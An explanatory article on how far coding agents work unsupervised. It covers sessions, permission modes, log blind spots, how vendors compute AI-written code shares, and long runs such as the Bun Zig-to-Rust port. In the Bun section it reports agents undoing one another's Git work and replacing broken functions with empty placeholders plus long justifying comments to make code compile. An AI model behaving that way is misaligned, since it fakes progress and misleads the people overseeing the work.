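# Coding agent autonomy: what vendors claim and what studies of developers observe

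## How a coding agent session works and where a person can step in

A coding agent is an AI model that works by itself on a codebase (the files that make up a program) in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the results. Several companies that build these agents say AI now writes most of their code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes models that a developer can leave running for hours on a large task. Researchers who watch professional developers use these agents report that the developers plan the work, follow it step by step and correct it.

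Both descriptions could fit the same afternoon of work, depending largely on which moments of a session someone counts. This section follows one small task from the first message to the finished change.

### From prompt to merged change

Suppose a web shop prints the wrong month on invoices issued on the last day of a month, and an automated test of invoice dates fails. A developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the project's folder and types a request, called a prompt, to fix the failing test. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent typically handles such a request by running the tests, reading the error output, searching for the relevant source files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again. Each action, such as reading a file or running a command, is a tool call. The agent uses the result of each call to choose the next, and one prompt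 can lead to dozens of calls.

A turn is all the agent's work between a message from the user and the moment the agent stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own usage records, measures a turn from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. A session is a connected series of prompts and turns, usually on one piece of work. A developer can close Claude Code and resume the next day under the same session identifier, so a session that spans two days may include only an hour of work.

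A developer can step in before the agent changes anything by writing a plan or having the agent draft one. In plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands but normally doesn't edit the source code until the developer approves its plan. The developer can also send the plan back or rewrite it in a text editor. For the invoice bug, the agent might propose replacing the whole date library, and the developer might ask for a two-line repair instead. Developers can also write standing instructions long before a session. Claude Code loads these from a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's glossary recommends for project conventions and "always do X" rules. A rule added in March, such as to leave the tax module alone, still applies in November.

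The developer also decides what the agent may do without asking. A setting that lets it act without permission for each action is generally called automatic approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In "accept edits" mode, it changes files in the project folder without asking but still asks before most other commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it rates as risky. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar range of settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its Auto preset lets the agent read files, edit them and run commands in the working directory automatically. OpenAI also lets users choose whether eligible approval requests go to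 them or to a reviewer agent.

Anthropic's new sessions used to start in Manual mode by default. On August 14, 2026, the default became auto mode for the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in current versions it is auto mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions. Approval counts from early 2026 and from that autumn therefore come from products that behave differently. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions, which could lengthen turns even if neither the model nor its users had changed.

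While the agent works, the developer can watch the commands and edits appear, answer permission requests, or step in. Pressing Escape interrupts the agent in the middle of a turn and cancels the running tool call. The developer can also type a correction and press Enter without stopping the agent. Claude Code holds the message until the current tool calls finish, and the agent then reads it within the same turn. GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot agent has an equivalent, which GitHub's *Steering and queueing* recommends for changing course without aborting the turn. Turn length therefore doesn't measure how long an agent worked without direction, since the developer may have redirected it five times during an unbroken forty-minute turn.

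When the agent stops, it leaves a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after. The developer reads it, runs the tests, and may check a specific case, such as printing an invoice dated January 31. If something is wrong, the developer can correct it in two ways, which *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) lists as separate stages in its framework for supervising coding agents. In Teach, the developer sends a follow-up prompt and the agent resumes work. In Manual Fix, the developer changes the code by hand. The developer then reviews the result and repeats the process until satisfied. A message sent after the agent's turn is called pushback if it corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed. The developer may also add the lesson to the agent's standing instructions, a stage called Update Assets.

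Then the developer, or the agent on request, makes a commit, a labelled set of changes in the project's history. One or more commits go into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared version of the code. Colleagues can comment on the pull request and ask for changes. Merging it means accepting the proposal. Steering is everything the developer does to direct the work before the merge, from the plan to the last hand edit.

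### Which of these acts leave a trace

Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a transcript file on the developer's machine. An organisation can also turn on a stream of events and counters, which Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents in detail. Together, these usage logs cover some human actions well and others barely or not at all.

| What the person does | What the agent's logs hold |
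|---|---|
| Writes a plan | The text, if it passes through the session; nothing if it stays on a whiteboard |
| Sets permissions | An event for each change of mode during the session, with the old and new mode |
| Approves or refuses an action | An event with the decision and where it came from |
| Watches the agent work | Nothing that tells watching from absence |
| Interrupts | A turn that ends early, which Anthropic can count |
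| Sends a correction | A message in the transcript; in the event stream, its length but by default not its wording |
| Edits code in another window | At most a note that a file has changed |
| Reads the diff | No event of its own |
| Merges on a code-hosting site | Nothing; the site keeps a separate record |

The approval event's source field distinguishes between a one-time yes, a choice of "don't ask again", and "config", which covers decisions applied from the settings without a prompt. In an ordinary terminal session, once a developer has chosen "don't ask again", the field reads "config" for every later match, so fifty automatic approvals may come from one deliberate choice. A yes from the keyboard shows that someone pressed a key, but not whether they had read the command.

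It is even harder to tell from the log whether a developer was watching. A developer who reads every command as it appears and one who has left the desk produce the same log if neither types anything. Park and colleagues treat these as two stages, Monitor and Wait, and in their framework a developer can move back and forth between them during a single run. Claude Code counts active time, split between keyboard interaction and the agent's processing, but this count cannot show whether someone was watching, because a person can read a screen closely without touching a key.

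Suppose the developer repairs the invoice function in another window. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file the agent has read changes on disk, but the change alone does not show who made it. Anthropic warns that the snapshots Claude Code keeps for undoing mistakes normally do not capture outside edits either, unless the session has also modified the same files. The commit includes the repair alongside the agent's lines, and by default Claude Code asks the agent to add a line crediting itself as co-author. Anyone who later counts the whole commit as AI-written also counts the developer's repair.

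I expect logs to understate steering, since reading and hand-editing leave the least trace of the acts in the table. Logs can also overstate it. "Yes, go on" and "no, wrong file" are both short human messages, so a record of only their length can't distinguish encouragement from correction. Logs can also miss review after the session. Anthropic concedes that agents other companies build on its models may look autonomous in its data but have human review downstream that it cannot observe.

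### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on a five-level scale by what they leave for the user to do. It defines autonomy as how far an agent's makers design it to operate without the user's involvement, which is separate from capability. A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program with only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. The paper illustrates this by moving one imaginary agent through all five levels, changing only how it interacts with the user and keeping the same model, tools and request.

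Their example is a research report on the economy, but the levels also apply to the invoice bug. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request, for instance by completing a line of code. A collaborator shares the planning and writing with the agent and can take over any part of its work at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent takes the lead and asks for preferences and advice. The developer answers by message and may be unable to edit the output directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is blocked, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential step. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and use an emergency switch.

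A session in Claude Code can pass through most of these roles in half an hour with the same model, partly because the developer can change the permission mode with a keystroke while the session runs. Our developer first reworks the plan with the agent, as a collaborator, then switches to auto mode and only answers when the agent gets stuck, as an approver. During a coffee break, the developer is close to being an observer. On returning, the developer finds the agent rewriting the tax module, stops it and explains what to do instead, much as a consultant would, and finally corrects the last line by hand.

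Feng and colleagues define their levels of autonomy by what the design allows. The developer could have taken over at any minute, even during the coffee break, so on a strict reading the whole session might count as collaboration, with no change of level. Anthropic uses "autonomy" more loosely, for something that emerges in use from the model's behaviour, the user's way of overseeing it and the design of the product. That looser sense seems more useful for asking how people work with coding agents, but it means that a session no longer has one level, and a measure can capture one stretch of it and miss the rest. Timing the longest turn would make our developer look like an observer, while counting corrections would make the same person look like a collaborator.

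There are five kinds of evidence about which roles people take in practice. Companies tend to publish a headline figure, such as a share of code or a number of hours, and they choose what it includes. Usage logs cover far more sessions than a researcher could watch, but they have the blind spots described above. In surveys and interviews, developers can report the silent reading that logs don't record, but only as they remember it. In direct observation, a researcher watches a developer work, either in person or on a video call. This is slow, and few people take part. Some developers have also made their session records public, so outsiders can compare the code the agent wrote with what the user typed in reply.

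## How companies calculate the share of code written by AI

The figure that companies publish most often is the AI-written share, the percentage of their code that they attribute to AI. As a fraction it looks simple:

AI-written share = code attributed to AI ÷ all the code counted

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, uses one version of this calculation in its usage charts. It divides the lines that came from AI tools by the total of those lines and the lines people wrote. Many companies publish only a percentage, so outsiders have to guess what the company divided by what. The same week of work can yield almost any percentage, depending on what the company counts.

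### What goes above and below the line

Suppose the developers at the web shop with the faulty invoices merge twenty pull requests in a week. Nineteen are ordinary changes of 100 lines each, of which a developer typed 50 and an agent wrote 50. In the twentieth, an agent replaces the date library throughout the code, which adds up to 18,100 lines. People typed 950 of the week's 20,000 lines.

| What the shop counts | AI-written share |
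|---|---|
| Lines merged | 95% |
| Lines merged, leaving out the library change | 50% |
| Pull requests that the agent wrote entirely | 5% |
| Pull requests with any agent code in them | 100% |

A single mechanical change raises the AI share of lines from 50% to 95%, even though the other nineteen changes stay the same. All four rows are accurate, so a company that wanted to look advanced could report the first or the last, and a company whose customers are nervous about AI-written code could report the third.

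GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, measures the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents open. Agents opened more than 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). If a developer has an agent write all the code in a terminal but opens the pull request personally, it may well not count as an agent's. A pull request that an agent opens counts whether or not anyone later accepts it.

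Companies also choose when to count. Suppose a developer accepts a 60-character suggestion in an editor, deletes 40 of those characters and types 30 new ones. The file now holds 50 characters, 20 of them from AI, so the AI-written share is 40%. Counting characters as they enter the editor gives 60 out of 90, or 67%. Counting later, at the commit or merge, leaves out the deleted characters, but the company must then decide whom to credit for a line that both the agent and the developer worked on. Larridin, which sells such measurements, credits AI with any code whose first version came from an AI tool, even if a developer edited it before committing. Its definition also permits counting by line, commit or pull request, so two clients could both follow it and get very different results. SWE-chat, a public collection of agent sessions, attributes code line by line, but this requires a record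 of the session, which a company's repository doesn't normally contain.

Larridin's definition includes code from autocomplete as well as agents, and so do some company figures. The share of code written by AI may therefore be larger than the share written by agents. A developer who accepts every autocomplete suggestion can reach a high percentage without ever using an agent.

The AI-written share depends partly on which code a company counts. Build tools produce files that neither a person nor an AI model wrote, and including them in the total lowers the share. Agents also write many small scripts that someone runs once and deletes, which raise the share if they are counted. Both choices affect Anthropic's figure.

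The share also depends on whether a company counts only new code or its whole codebase. A company that has ten million lines and adds a million in a year, three quarters of them from AI, can truthfully report that AI wrote 75% of its new code or about 7% of its codebase. Google's figures are for new code, but it is less clear what Microsoft's cover. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the figure at 20% to 30%, which TechSpot describes as the share of code in the company's repositories and some projects that is now "written by software". Read literally, this includes old code as well as new, which would make it a much bolder claim than Google's. It may also include code from ordinary generators, since "software" is a broader term than "AI". Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports the same remark as 20% to 30% of the code in some projects.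 Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, leaves out both the lower figure and the limit to some projects, reporting that AI "was generating about 30% of code" at Microsoft.

Other companies' figures vary in the same way. TechSpot lists Snap at more than 65% of new code, Airbnb at 60%, and Chime, a financial technology company, as rising from 29% to 84% of shipped code in four months. Chime's figure is for AI-assisted development, which could include a lot of code typed by people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used a similarly broad phrase in April 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article on AI that improves itself, he described OpenAI's models as "authoring or co-authoring" a share of the company's code close to the 80% that Anthropic reports.

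### Google's 25, 50 and 75%

Google's engineers have published a formula, so readers can check the company's figures to some extent. In 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reported that 2.6% of new code came from machine learning, among more than 10,000 Google developers. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that the share had reached 50% by June 2024. They divide the number of characters developers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones developers typed by hand. The total excludes text that developers copied and pasted.

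Four months later, in October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure about half as large. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), he said AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Pichai was more likely using a different total than reporting a drop in AI use among Google's developers.

The share of code attributed to AI can depend heavily on whether pasted text counts toward the total. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, reports the share both ways for the same four weeks of March 2025. AI suggestions made up 28.7% of characters when the total included pasted text (excluding whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more), and 70.6% when it left out pasted text. These percentages imply that of every 100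 characters in the larger total, roughly 29 came from AI, 12 were typed and 59 were pasted.

The lower number is close to the figure Google's chief executive, Pichai, gave publicly at the time. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his figure was around 30% in April 2025. This suggests that Pichai's early figures counted pastes and the engineers' 50% did not, though Google has not confirmed this.

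The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* dates Google's 50% figure to autumn 2025. On April 22, 2026, in Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), Pichai put the share of new code written by AI at 75%, describing the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still quoted the April figure six months later.

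Pichai doesn't say whether the 75% uses the old formula, and there is some reason to doubt it. The old formula counts the characters in suggestions that a developer accepts in an editor, whereas an agent edits the files directly. Pichai's post describes engineers "firing off agents", so Google must either have extended the formula to cover agents' edits or replaced it. Google may also have changed how it counts pasted text, which could have raised the share from 29% to 71% without anyone working differently. However, Pichai presents the 75% as a rise from 50% the previous autumn, which would be misleading if the definition had changed in between, and agents became much more capable over those months. Most of the rise from autumn to spring is therefore probably real, but the full rise from 25% to 75% is harder to trust because the figures may not all use the same formula.

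Pichai's wording on human involvement is also vague. "Approved by engineers" is a weaker claim than "reviewed", although The Decoder and Jacobs both report it as review. Large software companies commonly require a colleague to approve any change before it goes in, including changes typed entirely by hand. The phrase therefore establishes that an engineer approves the AI's code, but not how closely the engineer checks it.

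### Whether AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei answered that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

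Articles then reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded that the claim was false on the ordinary reading. Redwood based its conclusion on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It had no access to the company's code, so its numbers are informed estimates.

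Redwood estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines on average across Anthropic, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Merged lines are those that enter code that colleagues might use or the company might deploy. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count includes any code that was at all useful, even scripts that someone runs once. Redwood considered this second measure legitimate but hard to pin down, and doubted that listeners had it in mind, since most people who hear that AI writes 90% of a company's code will think of the product.

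In judging Amodei's prediction, Redwood excluded code that models generate during training and synthetic training data, since no employee would have written either. It counted code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as a quick web page for looking at experiment results, as long as it was the sort of thing an employee might have made. These rules are fairly generous to Amodei. Redwood was also generous in reading the prediction as being about Anthropic alone, because it would have looked much worse across the whole software profession.

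Redwood also argued that a 90% share would be less impressive than it sounds. It guessed that engineers with that share would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises the share. Employees at an AI company may also use the tools as much as possible to learn and test them. A reader objected in the comments that good developers answer for whatever they merge, so 90% of merged code ought to mean at least a fourfold gain in productivity. The objection is somewhat persuasive for merged code but less so for scripts. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output over having no AI. Those staff had a much newer model, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

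Redwood's sharpest criticism was that Amodei has an incentive to make people believe that the prediction came true and that AI is advancing quickly. It also said the clarification to Benioff came too quietly to stop the headline. Redwood advised against putting much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even about something as simple as a percentage of code. It said it would trust a precise figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, because more safeguards against error apply there. Redwood argued that if Anthropic considers the share important, it should publish the figure somewhere like a system card and explain what it counts.

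In 2025, Anthropic was having some trouble calculating how much of its own code was written by AI. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, told an NPR reporter that Claude Code wrote most of the company's code but declined to give a percentage. "We're still working on the science," he said (*Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, Michigan Public, 2025).

By January 2026 Cherny was less hesitant, and posted that "pretty much 100%" of code across the company came from AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%, and that the figure for Claude Code's own code was about 90%. A twenty-point range is unusual for a measurement. It may have reflected variation between teams, several ways of counting, or the lack of a settled number.

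Anthropic came closest to replying to Redwood in mid-2026, in a footnote to *When AI builds itself*. *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. In the footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Redwood had drawn the same distinction. The footnote doesn't mention Redwood or the earlier interview, and it doesn't give the merged share for October 2025, so the 50% estimate remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

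Anthropic calls its 80% figure conservative because its system for attributing lines misses some that Claude wrote, and because the remaining lines include auto-generated code and other material that no person typed, so people wrote less than 20%. Both reasons seem fair. Redwood had guessed that Amodei's prediction would come true, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after he made it. At 14 months Anthropic could report a little over 80%, from a count known to miss some of Claude's code, so that guess looks about right or slightly early.

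Also in May, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave a less careful number, saying on a podcast that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of the code.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic included the figure in its filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement can bring legal liability. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade-press report from October, put the 90% figure in its headline. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to an amended version of the filing. The news item doesn't specify whether "contributions" means lines, commits or pull requests. If it means merged lines, the share rose by about ten points in four months.

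Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, 金融界 gives Anthropic's amount of code per engineer per day as more than 45 times the 2024 average. That would be a fivefold jump in one quarter, which is possible, but the two figures may not count the same thing.

If an Anthropic engineer now produces 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes just over 90% of it, the remainder is nearly four and a half times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers are surely not typing four times as much as they used to, so either Claude's share is well above 90%, or most of the remainder is auto-generated material of the kind the footnote describes, or the two figures are based on different counts. In each case, the share not attributed to AI is a poor guide to how much code people write.

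A 45-fold increase in code also doesn't mean that the company gets 45 times as much done. Anthropic called even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by an outside evaluation group that saw internal data, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development instead of relying on line counts. Outsiders can't check most of that work, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

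Redwood's point about incentives also applies to employees below the chief executives. Jacobs reports that Meta set targets for some teams in the first half of 2026, under which 65% of engineers should use AI to write more than 75% of the code they commit. An engineer with such a target has a reason to let the agent make a change even when typing it by hand would be quicker. Some engineers told NPR about pressure to please their managers by inventing work that appears to use AI. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

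### Estimates from outside the companies

Researchers have also tried to estimate the share without relying on companies' own attribution. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. They ran it on more than 30 million GitHub commits by 170,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, that estimate is for the end of 2024, before Claude Code existed, so it is a poor guide to the present. The method has the advantage of applying the same test to every developer. But it uses only the finished code, so a function that an agent drafted and a person reworked could be classified as either AI-written or human-written.

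In a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, EconoTimes reports. That is well below what the AI companies were claiming by the end of that year, even though "significantly assisted" is a loose standard that should raise the number. Part of the difference is probably real, because people who build coding agents are likely to use them more than people at an insurer or a bank.

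### Why the share reveals nothing about steering

Suppose two developers at the web shop fix the same invoice bug. One asks the agent to fix the invoices and goes to lunch. The other spends an hour directing the repair, naming the function to change, rejecting two attempts, and having the agent rename a variable. If neither types any code, the AI-written share is 100% in both cases. The share depends only on who produced the code in the file, so it doesn't reflect the second developer's instructions, which were all messages to the agent.

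The share of code written by AI can rise even when developers supervise the agent as much as before. For example, a developer who used to correct the agent's last line by hand might now tell the agent to correct it. This takes little effort when the agent is already open, even for a one-word change, and a developer who does it every time is counted as writing no code. Some of the rise towards 100% may come from this change in habit.

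Some individual engineers report that AI writes 100% of their code. In January 2026, Cherny wrote that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months, and that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, each "100% written by Claude". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon gave the same percentage. There is no particular reason to doubt either of them. Three months earlier, Cherny had told NPR that an engineer should review every line of code, including what agents write, and that "in the end, it's a human that's doing the work". The two positions don't contradict each other. However, it is unclear whether anyone can closely review 49 pull requests in two days, and the 100% figure doesn't help answer that.

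An agent can also do a great deal of work alone and leave almost no code behind. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Few tasks in Anthropic's article come closer to full delegation, but a fix like this would add very little to a count of merged lines.

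### More code and more software

A high share usually comes with more code, which is easy to mistake for more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's records of when each one first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

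The increase is largest for lines of code, the unit in which Anthropic reports its own share, and smaller at each later stage. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. The study is observational, and developers who adopt a new tool may already be about to start a large project, which would inflate the estimates, though the matching should correct for part of this. The study also excludes most software that companies write for internal use, the source of many of the percentages above.

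Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that some of the gain in coding was similarly lost before it reached output. As agents wrote more of the code, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

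## What a claim of an hours-long unattended run measures

A share of code doesn't measure time, so vendors also publish how long an agent worked, such as seven hours, thirty hours or most of a week. The announcements rarely establish that the agent ran unattended, meaning without human input, for that whole time, though readers tend to assume it did.

### The announced records

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it cited a seven-hour run at a customer, the Japanese internet company Rakuten. The model spent that time refactoring an open-source project, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. Claims of longer runs soon followed.

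| Model or project | Announced | Duration | Task | Disclosed about human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 7 hours | Refactoring an open-source project | The model ran "independently" |
| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | More than 7 hours | Large, complex tasks during testing | The model worked "independently" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | More than 30 hours | Complex tasks with many steps | Nothing specific |
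| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | More than 24 hours | Tasks in OpenAI's internal evaluations | Nothing specific |
| Cursor's web browser | January 2026 | Close to a week | Building a browser from scratch with many agents | How Cursor organised the agents, but no count of interventions |

"Independently" could mean that nobody sent a message for seven hours, or only that nobody took over the keyboard. Anthropic claimed that Sonnet 4.5 could stay focused for more than 30 hours, which would still be true if a developer had sent it a new prompt every hour. Cursor's week is the length of a project that many agents worked on, so any one agent may have run for less time.

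### How developers keep a long run going

An unattended run that lasts all night needs some preparation. Suppose the web shop wants an agent to replace its date library overnight. If a developer just types "replace the date library" and goes home, the agent may well stop after twenty minutes, either because it treats the job as finished or because it is waiting for permission to run a command.

The developer starts by writing the goal into a file, with the rules the agent must follow. The agent also needs an automatic way to check whether it is finished. A test suite, the project's collection of automated tests, works well for this. The agent runs the tests, fixes a failure and runs them again, repeating this as long as any test fails. The agent can also check its work against an existing program. The shop could have the old and new code print the same ten thousand invoices and treat every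 difference as a bug.

After a few hours, the conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The tool then has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. OpenAI calls this compaction and trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work this way. A summary can omit details, such as a request to leave the tax module alone, which is one reason to keep such instructions in a file the agent can reread.

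A lead agent can also hand parts of the job to helper agents, each with its own context window. If an agent crashes or gets stuck, a script can start a new one, which reads the goal, the latest commits and the list of remaining failures, then continues the work. A run of several days may therefore consist of many shorter runs, one after another. The developer also grants permissions in advance, for example by choosing auto mode, because otherwise the run would stop the first time an agent asked for approval.

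People do most of the setup work before an unattended run starts, so the run's duration doesn't include it. In *Harness Engineering*, ericfode summarises OpenAI's February 2026 account of a product that three engineers, later seven, built in five months without writing any of its roughly one million lines by hand. The engineers designed the agents' environment, specified what they wanted and built feedback loops, an arrangement the summary describes under the heading "Humans Steer, Agents Execute".

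### Eleven days on Bun

The most detailed public account of a long run is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript and TypeScript code, and in May 2026 used Claude Code to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier and that the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. This is therefore also a vendor's account, although it includes a fair number of problems.

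Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig programmers have to free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept making Bun crash or leak memory. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner decided to port everything at once and leave improvements for later. The Rust would match the Zig as closely as possible, which makes a port easier to check.

Before any agent wrote Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in Bun's code, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then traced every data field in the codebase to work out how long it had to stay in memory, information needed to write the Rust version, and recorded the answers in a table. Other agents looked for errors in both documents, and Sumner read them too. A trial run covered 3 of the 1,448 files.

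The port consisted of about 50 workflows, each a loop in which one agent wrote or repaired code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the diff and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the project and together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

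Sumner had to intervene repeatedly. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began undoing one another's work with Git, the tool that records a project's history, and Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, while trying to get the code to compile, agents replaced broken functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Some of Bun's tests open thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk, so the agents' test runs needed strict limits, and the machine still crashed several times.

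For most of the eleven days, Sumner monitored the workflows, read their output for bugs and prompted Claude to change the loops. The policy was to fix the process that produced bad code rather than the code itself, so Sumner steered the agents mostly through their instructions.

Two days after the first full test run on Bun's servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On May 14 every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner verified that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the change, which added just over a million lines, more than anyone could read closely in the time available. Sumner read a lot of the Rust next to the original Zig and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

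After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of automated security review and acted on the findings. The port also introduced 19 known regressions (features that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. Some came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. Zig runs the code inside an assertion (a built-in check) in every version of a program, while the Rust equivalent is removed from the version that users receive. In one place the program needed that code, so a bug appeared in the released version but not in developers' own builds.

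Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which seems fair to both the person and the agents. But the task was also unusually suitable. Unlike most software work, it began with a complete, working copy of the desired result. Bun's tests are also written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version, and a full run on Linux makes well over a million checks.

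Near the end of the account, Sumner writes that Claude Code "kept 64 Claudes running for 11 days". Elsewhere Sumner gives 64 as the peak, and the commit history is very uneven. Agents made 695 commits in one hour on May 6 and about 50 on the whole of May 10. They may have spent much of May 10 running tests, which would produce few commits. Even if they did, eleven days is the length of a closely supervised project. Sumner doesn't report the longest stretch without human input, which was probably a night at most.

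### GitHub's fourteen weeks

GitHub's rewrite of the program that runs its Copilot agent took longer and was done in smaller steps. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists it with Bun among several large rewrites that companies undertook in 2026, and puts the result at about 800,000 lines of Rust. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), says the project would have been unaffordable before agents.

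*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that it also took about 14.5 weeks, automated tests, human review and 128 pull requests. The old and new code ran side by side, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout.

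Those pull requests gave people 128 occasions to stop or redirect the work, about nine a week. If all 800,000 lines arrived that way, the pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so probably nobody read every line carefully. Either way, the 14.5 weeks are the length of a project, as Bun's eleven days are, rather than the length of a run. They would sound like a record if GitHub had not divided the work into visible pieces.

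### Clock time, human time and time without input

Much of the confusion about long runs comes from mixing up three quantities. One is the clock time of the run. Another is how long the task would take a skilled person, and the last is how long the agent worked without human input. Suppose two models replace the web shop's date library equally well:

| | Slower model | Faster model |
|---|---|---|
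| Clock time of the run | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time a developer would need | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Corrections from the developer | 2 | 0 |
| Longest stretch without human input | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |

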